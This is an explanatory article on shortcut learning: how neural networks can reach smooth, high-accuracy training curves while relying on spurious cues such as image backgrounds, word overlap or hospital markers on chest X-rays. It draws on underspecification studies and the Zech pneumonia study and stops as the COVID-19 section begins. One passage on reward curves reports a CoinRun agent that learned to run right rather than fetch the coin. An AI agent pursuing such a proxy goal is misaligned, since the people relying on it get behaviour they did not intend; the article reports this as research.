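# Does a stable training curve show that a neural network has learned the intended features?

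## What does a training curve measure, and what is a shortcut?

A training curve plots a neural network's loss or accuracy against training time. Loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Research on "shortcut learning" disputes what many people assume, that a smooth curve leveling off at high accuracy is a sign that the network has learned what they wanted it to learn. A network can reach the same accuracy, with a curve that looks just as good, by using a shortcut. This means it relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer, such as the grass behind a cow or a hospital's marker on a chest X-ray. Whether the two cases can be told apart from the curve depends on what it is computed from.

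### How training produces the curve

A neural network that classifies images is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights using images that are already correctly labelled. At each step, the network makes predictions for a small batch of images, and a loss function measures how far those predictions are from the correct labels. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and an optimiser moves each weight a little in that direction. The learning rate controls the size of the move. One pass through all the training images is an epoch, and training usually runs for many epochs.

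Loss can change while accuracy stays the same. *Understanding Learning Curves*, part of a course from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives the example of a network that separates cats from dogs, where any output above 0.5 counts as "dog". If the output for a picture of a dog rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the answer is still "cat", so accuracy doesn't change. But under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the loss on a dog picture with output *p* is −ln *p*, so it falls from 1.20 to 0.92. Loss curves therefore tend to be smooth, while accuracy curves move in steps.

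A network with enough weights can memorise its training images, so engineers divide the data into three parts. They update the weights using only the training set. They use the validation set to track progress and choose settings such as the learning rate, and the test set only at the end. The textbook Deep Learning with Python explains that the test set is needed because every time engineers adjust a setting in response to a validation score, some information about the validation images leaks into the network. After many adjustments, the validation score overstates how well the network performs on new images.

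*Neural Network Training*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, describes a network that decides whether a handwritten digit is smaller than 3. It trains on 1,024 images in batches of 32, which makes 32 updates per epoch, and runs for 15 epochs. At the end, its accuracy is 96.5% on the training images and 91.2% on the validation images. Only the validation accuracy indicates how well the network handles new digits, and it needs to be compared with a baseline. One baseline is the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Three of the ten digits are below 3, so if all ten are about equally common, a program that always answers "no" is right about 70% of the time.

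In medicine, where healthy cases often far outnumber sick ones, researchers tend to report AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives an example with six positives and six negatives. From lowest score to highest, they are four negatives, a positive, a negative, two positives, a negative and three positives. The positive has the higher score in 32 of the 36 possible pairs, so the AUC is 32/36, or 0.89. The calculation uses no cut-off. If 90% of the patients in a dataset are healthy, a program that gives every patient the same low score has 90% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5. Like accuracy, though, AUC only compares outputs with labels.

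### What the curve can diagnose

Teaching material on these plots, also called "loss curves" or "learning curves", largely lists problems and the curve shapes that suggest them. (Wang's *Learning Curves* notes that "learning curve" can also mean a plot of performance against dataset size.) A loss that swings wildly suggests too high a learning rate or bad examples in the training set. A sudden jump may come from a burst of outliers or a division by zero in the input data. Regular cycles suggest that the images were not shuffled. Google's exercise set *Overfitting* gives the example of a hundred dog images followed by a hundred cat images. An error that rises from the start may mean a bug in the update code, according to lecture slides from the University of Illinois.

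Some of these faults are easy to produce on purpose. *Deep Learning with Python* trains a network on handwritten digits with a learning rate of 1, which is far too high, and accuracy gets stuck between 20% and 40%. At 0.01 the same network trains normally. The loss also sometimes stays level for a long stretch before it falls again, which Google describes as a false sense of convergence.

The most useful diagnosis comes from plotting training loss and validation loss together. When training loss keeps falling but validation loss starts to rise, the network is overfitting, which means it has begun to learn details of the training images that do not hold for others. The extreme case is a network trained on shuffled labels. Deep Learning with Python describes this case for images of the ten digits, where the training loss falls and looks healthy on its own, but validation accuracy stays at 10%,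 which is chance.

There are decent reasons to trust a smooth pair of curves. If validation loss falls along with training loss, the network has found something in the training images that also holds in images outside the training set, which memorisation alone cannot achieve. If validation accuracy is well above the majority-class rate, the network must be using information from the image. The curves also take little effort to produce and rule out many common faults. Hugging Face goes further and tells students to treat curves that level off as evidence that the network "has learned the patterns in the data" and is ready to use.

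The quoted words are literally true, because the network has learned patterns in the data. But a reader may mistakenly conclude from them that it has learned the patterns its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known version of this critique, attributes this mistake to a "same strategy assumption". People recognise objects largely by their shape, so when a network labels objects correctly, it seems natural to suppose that it uses shape too.

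### Four nested sets of decision rules

Any network that assigns labels to images implements a decision rule. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules into four sets, each inside the one before. They illustrate the sets with a toy task in which a network must tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon.

The outermost set includes every possible rule. For example, the rule "answer star whenever the image contains a white pixel" is in this set, but it fails because the moons have white pixels too.

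It contains the set of rules that give the right answers on the training images. A rule that only stores each training image with its label would belong to this set, but it would be useless on any other image. This failure is again called overfitting.

The third set contains the rules that also pass an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, which uses held-out images from the same distribution as the training images. In practice, engineers create this test by splitting one collection at random, which is also how they usually make a validation set. Whatever is typical of the training images is therefore also typical of the test images.

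The innermost set contains the intended solution, which uses the intended feature (here, shape). This solution passes both the i.i.d. test and an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, in which the images differ systematically from the training data. Shortcuts are the rules in the third set that fall outside the innermost set. They work on data like the training data but fail when a correlation in the training data no longer holds.

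A low training loss therefore shows that the network's rule is in the second set, and a good validation curve shows that it is in the third. Neither curve is evidence that the rule is in the fourth.

The toy task shows how a network ends up in the third set and stays there. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules could therefore separate the training images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network with three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. It easily classified new images of the same kind. When they tested it on images where location no longer predicted the label, its performance fell to chance.

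That drop is evidence that the network did not classify by shape, because a network that did would have kept its score. But an o.o.d. test can only detect a shortcut that depends on something the test changes. If the network had counted white pixels, moving the objects around would not have revealed it, and the experimenters would have needed images with random object sizes.

The location rule is not very simple for a person, because it requires combining left or right with top or bottom. A fully connected network can still learn it easily, since each pixel position has its own weights. A convolutional network, the standard design for images for much of the 2010s, applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the location shortcut. So the wrong rule a network learns depends on the network as well as on the images.

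Geirhos and colleagues say that a useful o.o.d. test needs images that differ clearly from the training data and have a well-defined right answer. White noise would meet the first condition but not the second, because it contains nothing to recognise. They also want a test to be difficult for most current models, and they accept that the tests will have to change as models change.

### Clever Hans and the rats

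Psychologists met this problem in animals long before anyone trained neural networks. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) describes a horse named Hans that appeared to do arithmetic in early twentieth-century Germany. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintentional changes in his handler's expression and posture, and that he stopped answering correctly when he could not see the questioner's face. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour. Rats have poor colour vision, and these were using the smell of the paint instead. This story is an anecdote from a personal communication in the early 1990s, not a published experiment. In both cases the remedy was effectively an o.o.d. test, which meant removing the suspected cue, keeping the task the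 same and checking whether the animal could still do it.

Comparative psychologists drew a rule from such cases. Lloyd Morgan wrote in 1903 that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough to explain it. Geirhos and colleagues propose the same rule for machine learning, where researchers would have to rule out shortcut learning before crediting a network with an ability such as object recognition. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the network has the ability. It doesn't show that a given network uses a shortcut, and Geirhos and colleagues say that networks can acquire high-level abilities.

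### Who decides what is intended

A rule based on shape and a rule based on location both fit every star and moon training image, and the preference for shape comes from people, not from anything in the images. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the article, says there is therefore no reason to expect the network to prefer one rule over the other.

Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) define this formally in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They start from a task and mark some features of the input as relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, however strong, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Suppose two projects train networks to sort pictures of birds into land birds and water birds, using the same images and labels. If the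 designers of one want the network to classify by the bird's own features, water in the background is a spurious cue. If the designers of the other want it to classify by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's features are the spurious cue.

The definition also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. Water birds spend more time near water, so a representative sample will contain that correlation. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the water-bird pictures, that correlation comes from how the pictures were collected, and more careful collection would remove it.

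An experiment can find out which feature a network relies on, as the one with the stars and moons did, so shortcuts are not a matter of taste. Only the judgement that the feature is the wrong one depends on what people want the network to do, and they may want more than imitation of people. In medicine, for example, the designers may hope for a rule better than the doctor's. Anyone can state the intended rule for stars and moons, but nobody can write out the full rule for recognising a disease on an X-ray, which is why people train a network on examples in the first place.

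## Why can a good curve go with the wrong features?

The network that sorted stars from moons by location passed its i.i.d. test. Because of how a program calculates the loss, the same can happen with any network if a shortcut works as well as the intended feature on the available images.

### The equal-loss argument

Each point on a loss curve is an average over a set of images. For *n* images, the loss is

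L = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where *x* is an image, *y* is its label, f(x) is the network's output and ℓ is the loss on a single image. The formula contains the network's outputs but nothing about how the network produced them. If an output is right, it adds the same small amount to the loss whether it came from the shape of a bird or from the water behind the bird.

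If two rules have the same average loss on the sampled images, nobody can tell from the loss which one the network has learned, even if the rules make mistakes on different images. The optimiser also works only from this loss, so when the losses are equal, nothing in the labels moves the weights from one rule to the other.

Validation images do not help distinguish between the rules either, because they come from the same distribution as the training images. If two rules have the same expected loss on that distribution, their validation losses differ only because of chance in which images were sampled. Collecting more validation images from the same source makes that difference smaller.

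*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that doesn't involve a neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects others at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so we can estimate that difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. For example, infections grow by about 10% a day if β is 0.2 and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.6 and D is 2 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 15% of the population is infected in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. In the paper's simulations, forecasts with the same early fit had peaks orders of magnitude apart.

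### A worked example

Suppose half the photographs in a collection show water birds and half show land birds. In 95% of them, the background matches the label, with water behind the water birds and land behind the land birds. The other 5% are conflict images, such as a duck in a forest, where the background and the bird point to different labels. The background is therefore a possible shortcut to the label. Researchers often use proportions like these. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes several datasets, including one of water birds and land birds, where the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of the training images and 50% of the test images.

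Now compare two rules. The background rule looks only at the background and gives the matching label a probability of 0.95. The animal rule looks only at the bird. Some birds are blurred or half hidden, so it is right 95% of the time, whatever the background, and it also gives its answer a probability of 0.95. Both rules are calibrated, which means that answers with a probability of 95% are right 95% of the time. Each therefore has a cross-entropy of

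−(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.199

On 2,000 validation images in the expected proportions, the results look like this:

| | Background rule | Animal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 1,900 images where background and bird agree | 1,900 | 1,805 |
| Right on the 100 conflict images | 0 | 95 |
| Accuracy on all 2,000 images | 95% | 95% |
| Cross-entropy on all 2,000 images | 0.199 | 0.199 |
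| Accuracy when agreement falls to 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Cross-entropy when agreement falls to 50% | 1.52 | 0.199 |

The rules give different answers on 190 of the 2,000 images, but their mistakes balance out in the average. The difference becomes obvious on new photographs where only half the backgrounds agree with the label. The background rule is 50% accurate on these, but its loss is 1.52 because it is still 95% confident when it is wrong. A program that always gave both labels a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69.

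A rule that uses both cues can have a lower loss than either of the two tied rules. It can be 99.7% confident when bird and background point to the same label, and give each label a probability of 0.5 when they point to different ones. If the animal rule's mistakes are unrelated to the background, the combined rule has a cross-entropy of about 0.083, less than half that of the animal rule. Its accuracy is still 95% if it breaks ties at random, but it is right on only 47.5% of conflict images. A network that already used the bird correctly could therefore lower its loss, and improve its training curve, by starting to rely on the background as well.

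D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. The best possible rule for the training distribution includes the spurious cue, so every well-trained network should have the same defect. They distinguish it from underspecification, where many rules do about equally well on held-out images and the training procedure provides no basis for choosing between them. This can happen when the birds are clear enough to identify without the background. A network that uses only the bird may then score as well as any other, but training won't necessarily produce it.

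### What the curve is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a curve should change someone's mind. Start with the odds that the network uses the animal and not the background, as they stood before anyone saw the curve. Then multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

probability of this curve if the network uses the animal ÷ probability of this curve if it uses the background

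Suppose an engineer knows how the photographs were collected and thinks there is a 30% chance that the network will learn to use the bird. Validation accuracy then rises smoothly to 95% and levels off. If both rules are equally likely to produce that curve, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the engineer should still think the chance is 30%. The curve shows that the network has learned something, but it isn't evidence about which of the two rules it has learned.

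A ratio of exactly 1 is an ideal case, and some curves would change it. The clearest example is a curve that rises above about 95%, the highest accuracy a pure background rule can reach on these photographs. A network with 99% accuracy makes 20 mistakes on 2,000 images, so even if all 20 fall on the 100 conflict images, it is still right on 80 of them. In general, if *e* is the error rate and *c* is the share of conflict images, accuracy on conflict images must be at least 1 − e/c. This lower bound is 80% when overall accuracy is 99%, and zero when it is 95%.

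This calculation only helps with a shortcut that somebody has thought of and counted. If a photographer's signature predicts the label in every image, there are no conflict images, and a network could get a perfect score by reading signatures.

An accuracy can also be suspiciously high. If ornithologists can identify only 85% of the birds because the rest are too blurred, a network that scores 95% is more likely to be using a shortcut, although it might be using details that the ornithologists miss. The ratio can also differ from 1 if the two rules take different amounts of time to learn, and Lim and colleagues find that networks tend to learn shortcuts faster. The engineer could also draw a separate curve for the conflict images, which in the worked example would level off at 0% for the background rule and 95% for the animal rule. But someone would first have to suspect the background and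 label it in every validation image.

### Networks that fit random labels

A training curve without a validation curve is even weaker evidence, as the digits with shuffled labels showed. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. They kept the networks, the optimiser and settings such as the learning rate the same. The labels now had nothing to do with the images, so one might expect training to fail or at least slow down a lot.

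It did neither. These are the results without any of the usual measures against overfitting, such as randomly cropping the images or penalising large weights:

| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
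| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The loss on random labels took longer to start falling, but then it fell quickly. An engineer might notice the delay by comparing the curve with a normal one, but both end at the same loss. Networks also fitted images of random noise. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, even though Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the new task.

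Measures against overfitting did not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels. The larger network still fit about 90% of ImageNet's random labels with such measures on, although AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR10 when large weights were penalized. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n images with d pixel values each. For 1,000 images with 100 pixel values each, 2,100 weights are enough.

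The result removes one reason to trust the training curve. If networks could represent only simple rules, they could not fit meaningless labels, and a low training loss would suggest that the rule also held for new images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out this reasoning and concludes from the experiment that the rules available to these networks are not simple in that sense. Theorists are still trying to explain why the same networks do well on new images when the labels are real.

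This failure is obvious from a validation curve, since test accuracy was at chance. But experiments with random labels don't show that networks with good validation curves differ from one another. To show that, researchers have to train the same network many times.

### Equal scores, different rules

D'Amour and colleagues repeated training procedures for image recognition, medicine and language, in most cases changing only the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the initial weights. They first checked that the resulting networks had nearly the same i.i.d. score. Then they gave them stress tests, each of which checks a particular requirement, such as recognising objects in blurred pictures. If the i.i.d. score determined what a network learned, these networks should also do about equally well on the stress tests.

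"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results for 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. Their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. Copies that scored slightly higher on the ordinary images did not reliably score higher on the pixelated ones.

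A bigger network trained on far more photographs was more accurate but had the same problem. The accuracy of its 30 copies had a standard deviation of 0.09 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast. ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, produced a smaller spread than the reduced-contrast images, but it was still about twice the ordinary spread for ResNet-50 and five times for the bigger network. Two copies of ResNet-50 also gave different answers on about 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

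The medical results are more mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina varied more in AUC on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on images from familiar cameras. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but sampling noise would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Among ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, accuracy seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of these differences. D'Amour and colleagues call the skin results exploratory.

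The researchers also trained 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, using three designs with five random seeds each. Sicker patients tend to have blood tests at unusual hours, so a model can use the time of a test as a shortcut. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell more in some versions than in others. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on test data from the same distribution as the training data, so a good score did not require the shortcut.

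The pronoun results are the most direct evidence about shortcuts. The task is to decide which of two people, such as a nurse and a patient, a pronoun refers to. Grammar and context are enough to answer, but a model can also guess from the gender that people associate with a profession. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 models that all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. To measure how much each model relied on stereotypes, they calculated the correlation between its preferences and the share of women in each profession in US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy, so models with nearly the same score could differ widely in how much they relied on the shortcut.

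The other experiments are less directly linked to shortcuts. A network that does badly on pixelated images may still be using shape, because pixelation damages shape too. The spread does show that networks with equal i.i.d. scores can behave differently on other data, as the equal-loss argument predicts. A small spread would not show that the networks had learned the intended features, because every copy could have taken the same shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues think their method underestimates the problem, since engineers make many arbitrary choices besides the seed.

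### A hundred copies of BERT

The widest spread comes from a language experiment in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen took BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They did this 100 times from the same copy of BERT, varying only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

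The training examples contain a shortcut. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the first usually implies the second, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. This shortcut fails on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which have the same words but different meanings. McCoy and Linzen had earlier helped to build a test set called HANS, which includes many such pairs, the text equivalent of conflict images.

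All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out examples, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. On HANS pairs where the subject and object had swapped places, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. It ranged from 4% to 76% for sentences such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", where a phrase separates the subject from its verb. Chance is 50% on HANS, because a model only has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second.

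Even the best model got a third of the swapped pairs wrong, so the models don't divide neatly into some that understood grammar and some that counted words. On some kinds of sentence, scores hardly varied because all the models failed. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", no model got more than 4% of the misleading pairs right. The seed determined how far a model relied on the shortcut for some kinds of sentence, but every run learned it for others.

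Later work found a pattern in this variation. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape, where each location is a setting of the weights and training moves downhill. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a result by Juneja and colleagues, who compared the models that did relatively well on the misleading pairs with those that failed. The two groups lay in separate valleys, although their scores on ordinary examples were nearly identical. So training had led the groups to different solutions, rather than to different points on the way to the same one.

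McCoy and colleagues suspected that the spread would be even larger if they also repeated BERT's original training. D'Amour and colleagues tried this with a larger version of BERT, training five copies from scratch and then training each copy on the inference task in 20 separate runs. Scores on ordinary examples again stayed within about one point (83.4% to 84.4%). HANS scores varied both between the five copies and between runs of the same copy, and they had almost no relation to the ordinary scores (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). The experiment can't show how much seeds matter in current models, which are far larger than this 340-million-weight BERT, but the equal-loss argument applies to a network of any size.

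### Choosing the best checkpoint

During training, engineers regularly save copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints. At the end, they usually keep the one with the best validation score. This helps prevent overfitting, but when the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images, engineers may pick the checkpoint that relies on the shortcut most.

In the bird example, validation accuracy is 0.95 times the accuracy on images where bird and background agree, plus 0.05 times the accuracy on conflict images. A gain of one percentage point on the agreeing images therefore offsets a loss of 19 points on the conflict images. Suppose an early checkpoint correctly classifies 95% of the agreeing images and 90% of the conflict images, and a later one 98% and 40%. The early checkpoint has a validation accuracy of 94.75% and the later one has 95.1%, so the engineer keeps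 the later one. On photographs where half the backgrounds conflict, the early checkpoint would score 92.5% and the later one 69%.

Even without a steady drift towards the shortcut, whether a network relies on the shortcut or the intended features can be close to random. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) tracks language models during training on the inference task. Accuracy on the ordinary validation examples follows a smooth, stable curve, while accuracy on HANS and on a test of reasoning about numbers swings widely. On the number test, two neighbouring checkpoints can have very different scores. Researchers in this area had routinely picked models by their ordinary validation score and then tested them on sets like HANS, so their conclusions could depend on where they happened to stop on the flat part of the curve.

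Choosing between seeds by validation score has a similar problem. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs in which the smaller version of BERT was trained to recognise paraphrases. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were on average only 0.09% better than the average run on the ordinary test set. Their lead on the validation set was mostly luck, so it was very weak evidence of better features. The larger version of BERT was less stable, and its validation scores were a better guide to test performance.

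Validation accuracy can sometimes predict performance on stress tests. Across very different models, i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy often rise together. In the BERT experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, models with higher ordinary scores tended to handle spelling errors better (rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.43), but for most of the stress tests the correlation was weak, and the model with the best ordinary score was not the one that did best under stress. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding a requirement specific to the application when choosing among models with similar scores, which for the birds could be accuracy on conflict images. If the models really are tied on the i.i.d. test, the extra requirement should reduce ordinary accuracy little or not at all.

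### Reward curves

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards instead of labels, and engineers plot its reward over time. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and a high reward curve fitted both. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. To check whether it was aiming for the wall beside the coin's usual position, they made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. In *CoinRun*, a paper promoting their own company's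 remedy, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the main experiment. Their ordinary agent got the coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% reached by a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, their agent went for the coin far more often.

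## What have medical-imaging networks learned instead of disease?

Medical images offer real cases of the problem that the worked example illustrated with imaginary bird photographs. Many features of these images correlate with a disease without being part of it. Some hospitals see far more of a disease than others, staff X-ray very ill patients at the bedside with portable machines, and treatment can leave tubes or ink in the picture. Hospitals record much of this information, so researchers can check whether a network depends on it.

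### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested them on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Their 158,323 X-rays came from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

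Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). Some of this difference probably reflects the patients. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels differed too. A program assigned Mount Sinai's labels from radiologists' written reports and counted an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

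The training was ordinary. The researchers took DenseNet-121, a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and trained it further on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They kept each patient's images in only one of the training, validation and test sets. They cut the learning rate tenfold after any epoch in which validation loss did not improve, and stopped after three epochs without improvement. By then the validation loss had levelled off, so an engineer looking at the curve would probably have seen nothing wrong.

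These are the AUCs on test images:

| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the network trained on both sources has an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images when they are tested separately. Pooling the images adds comparisons between patients at different hospitals, but it doesn't make pneumonia any easier to see.

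To see how much this matters, imagine a program that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score. Mount Sinai had 14,515 of the 15,868 images with pneumonia, and NIH had 110,767 of the 138,648 images without it. If the program compares a random positive image with a random negative one, it is right when the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH. It is wrong in the opposite case. When both images come from the same hospital the scores are tied, which counts as half right. The AUC then works out as the average of the two shares:

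AUC = ½ × (14,515/15,868 + 110,767/138,648) = ½ × (0.915 + 0.799) ≈ 0.857

Zech and colleagues tried such a program on their test set, where the proportions are slightly different, and got 0.861. A program that uses only the patient's hospital therefore scores higher than either single-hospital network does on images from its own hospital, and it would look like a decent pneumonia detector.

The same counts explain the network's AUC of 0.931 almost completely. About 75% of the pairs in the pool contain one image from each hospital, and the program above ranks nearly all of those correctly. If it broke ties within each hospital using the network's rankings, which have AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733, its overall AUC would be about 0.93. The network's score is therefore what we would expect from a mediocre pneumonia detector that also ranks almost every Mount Sinai image above almost every NIH image.

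For patients, the difference between 0.931 and 0.815 is large. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off on each test set so that the network caught about 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening program might. With those cut-offs, the network correctly classified as negative 70.6% of the pooled images without pneumonia, but only 23.0% of those from Indiana. More than three quarters of the people without pneumonia in Indiana would have had a false alarm.

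### Could the network tell the hospitals apart?

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if the hospital can be identified from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source of an X-ray. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (over 99.9% of each), and for 737 of 771 Indiana images.

One obvious trace is the laterality marker, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to distinguish the body's left side from its right. Hospitals use different tokens. Removing the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also identified the source. The researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, and on average about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Differences in how hospitals take, process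 or compress their images could leave such traces throughout the image.

Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the shortcut either. Another network sorted Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into inpatient wards and the emergency department with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers didn't notice until they looked through the images by hand afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were in an inverted colour scheme, with air white instead of black.

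These results show that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, Zech and colleagues varied how well the hospital predicted the disease. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall share with pneumonia at 5% in every set and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The second column below gives the AUC of ranking patients by hospital alone, calculated from the percentages as before.

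| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, pooled test images | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on the pooled images and in Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the network's AUC rose on the pooled images but not in Indiana. Of the five networks, the one with the highest AUC on the pooled images had the lowest AUC in Indiana.

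The pooled gains are much larger than chance would produce, but the losses in Indiana are less certain. The 95% confidence intervals there overlap, at 0.552 to 0.730 for the worst network and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one. A loss could also occur because the training images show little variety in what pneumonia looks like, since 990 of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia in the most unbalanced sets come from one hospital.

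The evidence from the unaltered data is more mixed than people who cite this study sometimes suggest. Performance dropped significantly in three of five comparisons between internal and external images. The two networks that were each trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospitals (p = 0.58 and p = 0.27). That may be because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop. Even for the network trained on both sources, the confidence interval in Indiana was 0.745 to 0.885. Zech and colleagues also had no analysis plan in advance.

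The network that gained so much from the hospital shortcut still had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana. The intervals overlap here too, but the result fits the combined rule from the bird example, where a network uses both the intended feature and the shortcut. Training on two hospitals may well have taught it more about pneumonia, though its internal score exaggerated the improvement.

### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

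In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Images of infected patients were scarce, so the groups often took them from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a system to find out what it had learned.

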